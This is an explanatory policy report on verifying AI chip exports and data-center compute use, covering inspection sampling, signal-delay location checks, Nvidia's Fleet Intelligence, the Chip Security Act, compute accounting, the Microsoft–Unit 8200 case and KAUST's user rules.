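An end-use check is a visit or inquiry by the licensing government to confirm that exported goods are where they should be and with whom they should be. Inspectors do not have to count every chip. Suppose that an operator should have 35,000 chips and that 350 of them, or 1%, are missing. An inspector picks 300 serial numbers at random from the delivery list and asks to see those chips. The inspector overlooks the problem only if all 300 happen to be among the 34,650 still present:

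(34,650 ÷ 35,000) × (34,649 ÷ 34,999) × … × (34,351 ÷ 34,701) ≈ 0.05

The calculation has one factor for each of the 300 chips in the sample, and it gives the inspector about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. Small losses are much harder to find. If only 35 chips are missing, a sample of 300 has about a 26% chance of including one, and the inspector would need to check roughly 2,900 chips to reach 95%.

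Inspectors have to choose which serial numbers to check from the delivery list. If 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips really had gone missing, an inspector who picked ten numbers at random from the full list would have had a 99% chance of picking at least one missing chip. Choosing from the machines on the data center floor would have revealed nothing wrong, however many the inspector examined. Inspectors should also read the serial number electronically from the chip where possible, since a printed label is weak evidence of the chip's identity.

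The draft Act accepts "periodic" audits, but Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that an operator with advance notice of a visit can move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. Nuclear inspectors make some visits at random for this reason. Rehman writes as a layperson, but the objection is sound, especially for an operator that has chips it should not have. An operator with too few chips would have to borrow the exact ones on the list, which is harder if the inspector names them only on arrival.

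Inspectors also need to check for smuggling. Epoch AI's list of smuggled chips includes a $120 million order of 2,400 chips, which was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff to make sure the customer had installed the equipment properly. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest using cameras between visits to help confirm that declared chips stay in the building. They consider physical inspection feasible immediately if the host grants access.

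BIS has few staff to spare for such visits. The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), projects that BIS would need 10 more full-time employees to carry out the Act, at an average of $240,000 each a year, or $12 million in total through 2031. The estimate covers writing rules, processing licences, finding unlicensed exporters and preparing reports for Congress. It does not cover visits to data centers, so existing officers would have to make them or BIS would have to rely on exporters and auditors. An exporter that inspects its own customer stands to lose sales if it finds a problem.

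### Location verification by signal delay

Location verification is technical evidence of where a chip is. The method that lawmakers discuss most often uses the time a signal takes to travel to the chip and back, which engineers call a ping. It works in five steps:

1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a new random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key, a secret code stored inside it, and sends the result back.
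3. The server checks the signature, which shows that the answer came from a holder of that chip's key and that nobody prepared it in advance.
4. The server measures the time between sending the number and receiving the answer.
5. The server calculates the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

No signal travels faster than light, and the signal has to cover the distance twice. With *c* for the speed of light and *t* for the round-trip time, this gives:

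distance ≤ *c* × *t* ÷ 2

For a round trip of 10 milliseconds, the bound is:

299,792 km per second × 0.010 seconds ÷ 2 ≈ 1,499 km

So the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. The true distance is normally shorter, because light travels through fibre-optic cable at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, cables take detours, and the chip needs time to sign. Using several servers narrows the area further, since the chip must be inside the circle around each server.

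A quick answer is strong evidence that a chip is near the server, because an operator can delay a signal but cannot make it travel faster than light. An operator therefore cannot make a chip in Shanghai appear to be in Singapore just by changing the timing of its answers. A slow answer proves very little, since a chip in Singapore may answer slowly when the network is busy, so the server should try again.

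The bound's usefulness depends on geography. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province to Singapore, is roughly 1,900 km away, so a chip that answers a Singapore server within 10 milliseconds can't be in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland. For a data center 150 km from the Chinese border, a server beside it would need an answer within one millisecond to rule out China. Such a site needs either a nearby server with a fast connection or physical inspection. Burga puts the method's precision at tens to hundreds of miles.

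One way a recipient could still defeat the check is to take the chip offline. This is easy, but the supplier would know that the chip had stopped responding. Burga argues that this alone would be a great improvement, because BIS could concentrate its few investigators on the chips that stop responding. An agreement has to limit how long a chip may go without responding, while allowing for chips that are offline for repairs or in secure facilities with no outside connection.

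The recipient could also falsify a chip's reported location. Scher and Thiergart identify the private key as the main weakness, because anyone who extracted it could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. They expected remote verification to need better chip security than was available in 2024, but Burga wrote in 2025 that existing functions on advanced chips were enough to begin. Scher and Thiergart consider a well-resourced government that wants to break a treaty, whereas Burga is mainly concerned with smugglers, who would have to falsify the locations of thousands of chips and still make a profit. Burga's standard seems more relevant to the smuggling that Epoch AI describes, at least until a government takes over the smuggling.

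Even a perfect location check would not identify the user, so the checks on remote customers are still needed. Location checks would also add little for H200s sold legally to China, where the concern is that a chip might move from a shopping company to a military laboratory, perhaps in the same city.

### What Nvidia has offered

Nvidia already has software that can do part of this. Fleet Intelligence is a free service that lets customers monitor their chips by installing a small open-source program on their servers. The program, which Nvidia describes as read-only, sends data on use, temperature, power and faults to Nvidia's cloud, and lists the chips by site. TechInformed, citing a Reuters article, reported that Nvidia's tool estimates location partly from how long communication with Nvidia's servers takes.

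On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence service. Nvidia also promised to keep visiting customers' sites after delivery, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). Nvidia said that the service already monitored more than 100,000 chips. Megaspeed alone had bought more chips than the service monitored.

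The condition has gaps. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave neither a start date nor the exact method for verifying location during audits, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia disclosed no penalties. A front company that buys servers only to pass them on may not count as a neocloud. The service can cryptographically confirm that a chip is genuine and its configuration is unaltered, but only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, so Nvidia has weaker evidence about the H100 and H200, which belong to the older Hopper generation.

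### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make such voluntary measures mandatory. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on March 26, 2026, a week after the Supermicro indictment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). By November the Senate had added it to its version of the annual defense bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Support grew that month after reports of a past relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect of spying.

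On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker whose approval the bill needed to enter the final defense package. People familiar with the talks told Eastland (*US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*) that the text had changed very little. Both chambers still have to pass the package, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century, so as of December 5 the Act is likely to become law.

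The draft that Huizenga, one of its sponsors, offered in June 2026 shows how the Act would work, although the final wording may differ. The Commerce Department would have 210 days to report to Congress on possible mechanisms, 270 days to propose a rule and a year to finish it. From then on, each advanced AI chip that a company exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country would need a "chip security mechanism" that gives reliable evidence of whether it has gone to a forbidden destination. The department could accept:

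- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic statements from a reliable company, usually an American one, that it can account for every chip;
- location checks by signal delay;
- other mechanisms that give significant confidence.

The department may set different requirements for different regions and companies, so an American cloud company in Japan might only have to sign a statement while a new reseller in Malaysia had to install location software. This makes sense because the risk differs, but the Act's strength then depends on the rule the department writes. Huizenga's draft also leaves two useful powers optional. The department "may" keep a register of every exported chip with its location and user, and its rule "may include" a duty to tell BIS when a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip is in a permitted place. Without that duty, a supplier could lose contact with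 many chips and not report it. The March version that Rehman quotes required the rule to include the duty.

The draft does not direct the department to require hardware changes or features that disable a chip. As a result, Infobae notes, the government might learn that a chip was in China and still be unable to switch it off. The draft would not apply to chips inside the United States, and the new requirement would apparently cover chips already abroad only when someone moved or transferred them. The department could waive the Act's requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness, but it would first have to meet other conditions and give Congress 30 days' notice with a quantitative analysis.

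The timetable is slow for AI. According to Rehman, the 2025 version gave the department 180 days to require the first mechanisms. A deadline one year from enactment would fall around December 2027, and improved mechanisms could take until about 2030. These are maximum periods, and the department could start sooner with signal delay because that method needs no new hardware.

### The case for easing controls on traceable chips

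Supporters of location verification argue that it would let the United States export more chips. If BIS cannot tell which chips will end up in China, it has to restrict sales to any country smugglers might use, and honest buyers there may turn to Chinese suppliers. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that with verification, BIS could approve more sales and pursue only the suspicious cases. Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying the Stack* (2026) makes a similar case for building verification into data centers from the start. The firm discloses that it earns money from overseeing security at such projects, so its conclusion should be treated with some caution.

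Burga, who works at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposed specific limits based on this idea. Under the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule, a company in many countries could have bought about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. He would cut this to about 200 where the risk of diversion is high, but keep the higher limit for chips with approved security features. Sellers would then have a commercial reason to develop such features. If someone later defeated the features, the limit would be no looser than under the original rule. BIS could apply the same design to any quota.

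A government that instead raised its limits in return for security features would take a greater risk, because it could not recall the additional chips if the features failed. Burga would not ease controls for China or Russia at all, since a determined government may be able to defeat any mechanism. The draft Act would require the Commerce Department to recommend any changes that would allow more flexibility in where chips with these mechanisms can be sent, but would not require it to loosen any controls.

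Verifying the chips' location does not seem enough on its own to justify a large increase in exports, because the buyer could still rent every chip to a Chinese developer. A better agreement would raise the export limit for a buyer that accepts location checks and also shows who its customers are.

### Cost, privacy, security and trust

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm it. Nvidia's announcement in late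 November makes it difficult to claim that tracking is infeasible, at least for its newer chips.

Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded in September 2026 that signals were the cheapest of the options, according to Infobae. This is plausible because software checks do not require travel to places such as Malaysia. The Congressional Budget Office expected the Act's private-sector mandate to cost less than $214 million a year. That estimate covers only companies that do not need an export licence but must supply information on request. It excludes the cost of new licence requirements, because the law does not treat them as mandates.

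Small sellers may feel the burden more than Nvidia does. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that honest customers who had already passed screening now faced another layer of compliance. He was also willing to adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped those customers get approval, which is the incentive Burga wants to create.

The privacy objection is weak against a bare location signal, which reveals a broad area and nothing about the work on the chip. It is stronger against Nvidia's software, Fleet Intelligence, which also reports how heavily each chip is working, how much power it draws and when it fails. A cloud company may not want its supplier to have that data. A contract could solve much of this by letting the supplier pass only the chip's identity and approximate location to BIS, and by keeping the other data with the operator.

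Any program that answers outside signals also gives attackers something new to probe. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* reports that software experts told Reuters location verification is possible without weakening a chip's security. The draft Act requires the Commerce Department to examine new vulnerabilities each time it considers stronger mechanisms. A check that only times signed answers doesn't need the ability to change anything on the chip, so it should be much safer than a feature that can slow or stop it.

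Buyers may still not believe this. China's cybersecurity agency has questioned Nvidia about whether its chips contain backdoors, hidden ways for the United States to get in. Nvidia denies that they do. Customers elsewhere can read the source code of Nvidia's monitoring program and see what it sends, but they cannot inspect the chip's internal software in the same way. Buyers have few alternatives for now. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. A buyer that needs tens of thousands of advanced chips will therefore probably accept location checks, even if it would rather not.

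## Conditions on what the computing power is used for

A supplier may know where its chips are and who rents them without knowing what they are used for. To cover that use, an agreement needs conditions on it and a way for an overseer to check compliance.

### Five conditions on use

The most common condition is a ban on certain purposes. Microsoft's standard terms forbid customers to use its cloud for mass surveillance of civilians. Its AI code of conduct also requires them to keep human oversight and control who has access, as Microsoft (2025) explained in a statement on its work in Israel. Such bans are hard to check because speech-to-text software does much the same arithmetic for a call center as for a spy agency. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, therefore covers only rules that can be expressed as measurable properties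 of a model, its data or its code. A limit on military use might become a limit on training data about weapons, but a developer could respect that limit and still sell its model to an army.

Advance notice is a duty to tell a regulator before starting a training run above a stated size. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty with a threshold of this kind, above which developers would face audits of their models, information security and governance. The timing of the notice matters because large clusters work quickly. Suppose that a cluster has 10,000 chips, each rated at 10^15 operations per second, and gets 40% of that speed in practice. It reaches 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, in about a month:

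10^25 ÷ (10,000 × 10^15 × 0.40) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 29 days

A regulator that hears about the run only when it crosses the threshold cannot review the plan before training starts. The clause should also count the operations used to train the starting model. Otherwise a developer could split one long run into several short ones and report none of them.

Under a workload declaration, the operator or its customer reports the model, data, code and amount of computing used for each large job. A duty to retain records lets someone check the declaration later. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the records costs roughly 0.01% as much as running a large model on the same data. Privacy is a bigger obstacle than storage, because the records may include what users typed. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping records for only a few days, exempting small customers, or letting large customers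 hold their own logs and submit them on request. The operator could also keep only a random sample. It would send the overseer a hash of each record, a short digital fingerprint that reveals nothing readable, and the overseer would pick which records to keep without seeing any of them.

Some agreements may require proof that a developer tested a model for dangerous abilities before wide use. A signed report is weak proof, because the developer could test one version and release another. The tester can take a hash of the weights during the test and compare it with a hash of the model in use. The hashes will differ if anyone has changed the weights. A match confirms that the tested model is the one in use, but not that the tests were any good. Baker and colleagues consider it an open problem to design tests and rules that achieve a policy's aims.

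### Compute accounting

Compute accounting compares the work a cluster could have done with the work its operator declares. Take the same 10,000 chips over 90 days, which is 7,776,000 seconds:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 operations

If the operator declares 2.0 × 10^25 operations, another 1.1 × 10^25 need an explanation, which is enough to train an undeclared model above the EU's threshold. But the calculation relies heavily on the cluster's 40% utilization, the share of its rated speed that it achieves. Chips lose time when they wait for data, break down or run badly tuned software.

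| Actual utilization | Operations in 90 days | Left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 2.0 × 10^25 | Almost nothing |
| 30% | 2.3 × 10^25 | 0.3 × 10^25 |
| 40% | 3.1 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 50% | 3.9 × 10^25 | 1.9 × 10^25 |

An operator could explain the entire gap by saying that its chips achieved only 26% utilization, and this might well be true. According to Baker and colleagues, utilization ranges from below 1% to around 90% depending on the work, the hardware and the software, although training runs commonly reach about 50%.

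Baker and colleagues describe three ways to narrow the uncertainty. The simplest is to count chip-hours and assume that the operator did its declared work efficiently. The cluster has 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. At 40% utilization, the declared work needs this many:

2.0 × 10^25 ÷ (10^15 × 3,600 × 0.40) ≈ 13.9 million chip-hours

The remaining 7.7 million chip-hours equal about 3,570 chips working the whole time. An inspector should assume a fairly high utilization. If it assumes 40% but the operator secretly achieves 50%, the declared work takes only 11.1 million chip-hours, and the operator can hide another 2.8 million in its accounts. But a high assumption makes an honest operator with poor software look guilty. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspecting side could help such an operator improve its software.

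Another way is to estimate the operations from the electricity the chips draw. The estimate needs correcting because developers often have chips repeat some calculations during training to avoid fetching stored results, and a declaration counts each calculation only once. The energy needed per operation also depends on the type of work and the cooling. The weather has some effect too. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, it noticed that its chips' speed varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day.

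Inspectors could also record how power use changes over time and compare the pattern with what the declared job should produce. It is not yet clear how easily an operator could fake the pattern by running the declared job in fewer chip-hours.

Any remaining error matters more in a larger data center. If inspectors can narrow utilization to between 35% and 45%, the uncertainty for 10,000 chips is about 0.8 × 10^25 operations. For 100,000 chips it is 7.8 × 10^25, enough to hide the training of several undeclared models above the EU's threshold. Compute accounting is therefore a poor way to enforce the American limit on remote access by Chinese companies, since the 758 H100s that cross it would be less than 1% of a 100,000-chip center. The operator's records of which customer used which chips are much more useful for enforcing that limit.

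### Checking that a declaration is true

An operator can also close the gap by declaring work that it never did. It might claim to have run the same job twice, or submit code full of calculations that the chips skipped. Inspectors can detect much of this by repeating part of the work:

1. During training, the developer saves copies of the model's weights at regular intervals.
2. The inspector picks some of these intervals at random.
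3. For each one, the inspector loads the earlier copy and runs the declared code on the declared data.
4. The inspector compares the result with the later copy.

Small differences are normal because chips do not always do calculations in the same order. A large difference suggests the declaration is false. Suppose a run has 1,000 intervals and the developer invented 100 of them. An inspector who repeats 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one invented interval, using roughly 3% of the computation of the original run.

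This method can fail if the developer designs its code or data to deceive the inspector, for example by hiding finished results in the training data and loading them when needed. Baker and colleagues list defenses against such tricks, including limits on how developers structure their code, but they acknowledge that the defenses are rules of thumb and that someone may find a new trick.

Because results will often be unclear, the agreement should set out what happens after an unexplained gap. Baker and colleagues suggest first requesting clarification, then carrying out a focused investigation, then inspecting more intrusively. In extreme cases, the overseer could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation. For a gap of 1.1 × 10^25 operations, maintenance logs that show thousands of broken chips might resolve the question in a day.

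### Six layers of verification

Compute accounting is only part of verification, which Baker and colleagues divide into four claims that an overseer has to confirm: the declared work took place, it followed the rules, no other large jobs ran in known data centers, and no hidden data centers exist. A cheater will choose whichever claim is easiest to fake. If inspectors have a 90% chance of catching a false declaration but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden data center, a rational cheater will build a hidden data center. The inventories and location checks that help suppliers find missing chips are therefore also necessary for enforcing rules on use.

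For each of the four claims, Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent sources of evidence, which they call layers.

| Layer | How it works | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features on the chip | The chip signs a record of the code and data it ran | Early versions exist, but skilled attackers can probably defeat them |
| Network taps | Separate devices copy some of the data that passes between chips, and inspectors compare it with the declared work | Needs development; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
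| Analog sensors | Meters record power use and similar signals for compute accounting | Simple meters exist, but reliable methods of interpreting them do not |
| Whistleblower programs | Employees report violations privately, perhaps for a reward | Usable now |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for inconsistencies | Usable now |
| National intelligence | Governments use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | In use now, but only by states |

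Security features on the chip could give the most exact evidence, because with the other methods inspectors have to infer from outside what the chip did. They are also the hardest to repair. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's features of this kind. Software updates can fix some flaws but usually not those in the hardware, which may require replacing the chips. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion. Taps and sensors are easier to repair because inspectors can add them to existing chips and replace them if they fail.

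The three layers that rely on people need no new technology. Large AI projects involve many people who might notice a violation. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 to Gemini. Whistleblowers also strengthen the technical layers, because an operator that wants to tamper with a sensor needs someone to do it. But a government could reduce the chance of whistleblowing by using a small, loyal and closely watched team, and the number of potential whistleblowers will fall as AI takes over more of the engineering.

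Baker and colleagues, however, want evidence that would hold up even if a government, its chipmakers and its cloud companies all conspired to deceive the inspector. Most access agreements involve less suspicion. When an American cloud company rents chips to a customer in Malaysia, the company controls the machines and can check the customer's declaration against the chips' own performance counters, without separate sensors. This check is much harder when the recipient runs the data center itself, or when the overseer distrusts the operator as much as the customer.

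### What governments could verify, and when

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report led by researchers at the University of Oxford, considers which agreements between states could be verified now and which could be verified after five years of serious effort. The researchers deliberately made the task difficult by assuming, for example, that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centers, and that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work that future treaties may still need to cover.

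| Agreement | Verifiable today | After five years of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing AI chips | Yes, if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse | Yes, with the same limit |
| Pooling resources for a shared international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Rules on what data centers compute | No | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to emergencies in computing | No | Maybe |
| Rules on AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

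A government that sends chips abroad today can confirm that they arrived, but it can't reliably verify what another state computes with them. Harack and colleagues expect chip-sharing agreements to improve only marginally over the next few years, and think the risk of misuse will remain the main limit. This seems somewhat too pessimistic given their own finding on data centers. If inspectors learn to verify what data centers compute, a recipient could use the same methods to show that it is keeping its promises about imported chips.

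Harack and colleagues published in July 2025, so their five years would end in mid-2030 if serious work had started at once. Many access agreements will last longer than that. A supplier could therefore accept declarations and interviews at first, with a clause requiring the operator to install verification equipment once an agreed independent body has approved it.

Baker and colleagues are similarly hopeful about technical verification, though they stress that many of the necessary devices do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested. The two studies' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because Miles Brundage, who works on AI verification, co-wrote both.

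### Inspection without disclosure

An inspector must be able to check whether an operator followed the rules, but must not learn the operator's trade or state secrets. This is difficult because declarations contain things a rival would want to steal, such as model weights, training data and code. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which led the Oxford report, points out that a scheme suitable for road traffic data might be impractical for state secrets or the Coca-Cola formula.

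One proposed solution is confidential computing, a security feature that several makers already build into AI chips. The operator and the inspector each supply encrypted data that only one program can open, and both read that program's code beforehand. The chip runs the program and signs the result, so the operator knows nobody copied its model and the inspector knows nobody altered the test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has tried a version of this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. A test between rival states would be much harder than this pilot between willing partners, because a state could put great effort into breaking the chip's security.

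The alternative is to rely on a secure building instead of a chip. The inspecting side supplies and runs a small cluster, so it trusts the computers. The operator being inspected controls the rooms around them, checks everyone who leaves and limits what information can go out. It can then bring in its model for testing without much fear that the model will leak. One plan from Harack and colleagues relies mainly on a shared data center of this kind, which both sides have verified, and on simple monitoring hardware inside ordinary data centers.

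Both methods work by limiting how much information comes out. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, or about 1.1 × 10^12 bits. A test that reports only pass or fail releases one bit. An inspector who ran one test a day and used every answer to steal one bit of the model would need about three billion years to copy it. Longer reports are riskier. A report of a few kilobytes would still be useless for copying the weights, but Baker and colleagues warn that it could reveal a valuable algorithm.

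An inspector also learns little from a pass-or-fail answer when something goes wrong. A human inspector who can look at intermediate results will find more problems but also remember more secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI systems might eventually do this work, because operators could wipe the systems' memory afterward. Both sides would then have to trust the AI inspector.

Whistleblowers need a different kind of protection, because an employer that watches its staff could easily notice who contacts an inspector. Baker and colleagues suggest sending many employees on regular visits of equal length to a building that the inspector secures. There, each employee could use a supervised computer to read the company's declarations, which the inspector would not see. The employee could then say whether the declarations match the work, without the employer seeing the answer.

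### What Microsoft learned without reading customer content

Microsoft's 2025 investigation of Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence agency roughly equivalent to the US National Security Agency, tested how much a cloud provider can learn about a customer within such limits. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the unit's commander met Microsoft's chief executive in late 2021 and won support for a separate, customised area of the company's Azure cloud. The unit then used it to store recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls. Leaked documents suggest that by July 2025 the Israeli military as a whole kept 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio.

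Microsoft's first review missed this. The company and an outside firm interviewed dozens of employees and read internal documents, and in May 2025 Microsoft reported finding no evidence that the Israeli defense ministry had broken its terms. IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* gives as one reason that the most knowledgeable employees said the least. Executives later had to consider whether staff in Israel had concealed information. Interviews can already be used to check compliance, but they work badly when the people who know the relevant facts have reasons to protect the customer.

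The Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call revealed the storage in a joint investigation published on August 6, 2025. The investigation drew on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 sources from the company and Israeli intelligence. Microsoft said it had not known about the surveillance. The Israeli military denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data.

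Microsoft then hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. Without opening the ministry's files, the reviewers found evidence that it had used storage in the Netherlands and AI services, which supported parts of the reporting. On September 25, Microsoft announced that it had disabled ministry subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services. Smith said that the company's cybersecurity work for Israel would continue. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, the ministry had a chance to show that its use was within the terms.

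Billing and usage records show how much storage an account uses, where the data is and which services process it, but not whether the files contain phone calls or satellite pictures. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* criticises the final summary partly because nobody examined the data itself. Still, the records were enough for Microsoft to act once it had a specific allegation to compare them with. It presumably had many of the same records in May, when it found nothing.

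If the contract had required a workload declaration stating what the unit would store, how much and for what purpose, Microsoft could have compared it with its records much earlier and questioned any mismatch without opening a file. A false declaration would itself have been a breach. An intelligence agency might have refused to sign such a contract, so Microsoft would have had to weigh the requirement against the income it might lose. In 2023 it expected the partnership to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years.

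Microsoft acted 50 days after the investigation appeared, and the customer had apparently prepared by then. *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, the Irish Examiner's reprint of the Guardian's report, cites sources who said the unit moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the investigation's publication and planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) reports that Israeli military officials told local media the unit had backed up its data and lost no operational capability. Microsoft ended its own part in the surveillance, which probably continued without it. A duty to preserve records as soon as a credible allegation appears would at least have kept evidence for a court or regulator.

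Microsoft has since promised closer review of national security contracts before it signs them, periodic reviews of how its policies apply when circumstances change, and an anonymous channel for employees to report concerns. It is also examining how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries, which could matter a great deal if secrecy rules stop local staff from telling headquarters what a customer is doing. None of the announced steps requires customers to declare their workloads.

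## Security and reporting conditions on data centers in the Gulf

Conditions on customers, location and use each cover only part of the risk, so the US government has attached several conditions at once to some data centers in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which are spending heavily to become suppliers of computing power. A Saudi university has published detailed rules for its users, but the terms for the region's two leading AI companies remain mostly secret. In July 2026 the United States stopped requiring licenses for the chips that one of those companies buys.

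### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS tried to write a standard set of conditions in the AI Diffusion Rule, published on January 13, 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule sorted more than 100 countries into tiers with different limits on chip imports. An operator could get better treatment by becoming a validated end user, a company that BIS approves in advance so that it does not need a licence for every shipment. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes two versions of this status. A national validated end user could receive chips up to a limit for its country. A universal validated end user could build in many countries, but the rule limited where it could place its AI computing power.

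Both kinds of operator had to meet conditions on security, staffing and reporting. JD Supra (2025) notes that BIS put the baseline security obligations in an annex to the export regulations, so a company could read them before deciding to build. The location limits probably also helped oversight, because they stopped an operator from moving most of its chips to countries where American officials have little power to inspect them.

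Companies would have had to comply with the rule from May 15, 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. The administration drafted a replacement but withdrew it from White House review in March 2026, reportedly because agencies disagreed about its scope and how to treat allies, according to Alvarez & Marsal. In July, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that the administration no longer planned to replace the rule.

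The remote-access rule of November 2026 formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. Holland & Knight list the data center authorization among the parts that BIS removed. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS kept other parts, including the worldwide reach of its controls over advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology. BIS wrote that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced" (quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026), so there is no record of how well its conditions would have worked. Gulf operators instead worked under conditions in licences that BIS negotiated with each recipient individually.

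### KAUST's rules for its users

King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia runs a supercomputer called Shaheen III, which has one partition of central processors (CPUs) and another of the graphics processors (GPUs) that developers need for AI. KAUST's *Supercomputing Core Laboratory High-Performance Computing Systems Procedures for Terms and Conditions* (2024) covers the CPU partition and a smaller cluster called IBEX, but not the GPU partition. It still shows in detail how a Gulf operator turns American licence conditions into daily procedure.

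A research group from outside the university that wants to use the CPU partition goes through five steps:

1. Its organization signs an application that establishes a relationship with KAUST's computing laboratory.
2. Each person who will use the machine files an individual application.
3. The project leader submits a detailed proposal, which needs the endorsement of a research computing committee and the approval of the vice president for research.
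4. KAUST checks the people and the organization against the Consolidated Screening List, the US government's combined list of restricted parties.
5. Once the project is running, its leader reports on it at least every three months.

KAUST admits organizations and citizens from two American lists of countries, which together include China and Russia but not Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Syria. A Chinese researcher can therefore apply, although KAUST may have to refuse because of the screening list or a condition in its export licence. If KAUST's lawyers approve, the committee can also make exceptions for parties that appear only on the Unverified List, which covers foreign companies whose legitimacy BIS could not confirm.

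KAUST bars military, national security and intelligence work on both systems. It also bars work on weapons, on rockets and drones that could deliver them, on plants for chemical or biological weapons, and on nuclear fuel facilities in countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On the CPU partition, it also permits only listed fields, from desalination and clean combustion to crops and microbiology. A list of permitted fields is easier to apply than a ban because a reviewer only has to decide whether a project belongs to a listed field and does not have to guess at a hidden purpose. But some of the listed fields are broad, such as computational fluid dynamics, which engineers use to design both wind turbines and missiles.

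The quarterly reports work much like workload declarations. The project's leader has to describe everything the project did on the machine since the last report, compare its progress with the approved schedule and say when the project will finish. KAUST charges projects for their use, so it also has records it could check the description against.

Some of KAUST's housekeeping rules make this harder. KAUST deletes files in temporary storage that nobody has opened or changed for 60 days, so results from the first month of a quarter may be gone before the report on that quarter arrives. Project folders last longer. Laboratory staff normally install all software, which gives them a chance to notice a program that does not fit the project. But if they reject a request, the user may still install the program, provided this breaks no other rule. KAUST could fix both problems with little effort by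 keeping a random sample of each project's files until it has reviewed the report, and by recording every program that users install themselves.

KAUST also controls chips outside its supercomputer. Its *GPU/Export-Controlled Component Procurement Procedure* requires professors and students to get approval before buying a powerful GPU, even for a single workstation. Without such a rule, a department could gradually build a small cluster that the supercomputer's licence conditions would not cover.

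### The outside consultant at KAUST

The GPU partition of KAUST's Shaheen III was the fastest supercomputer in the Middle East in June 2026 and ranked 22nd in the world. Because its chips are much more sensitive, it has an additional overseer, Alvarez & Marsal, a third-party security consultant approved by the US Commerce Department. The firm's white paper recommends that other operators hire such consultants too, so its account of KAUST comes from a participant with a commercial interest.

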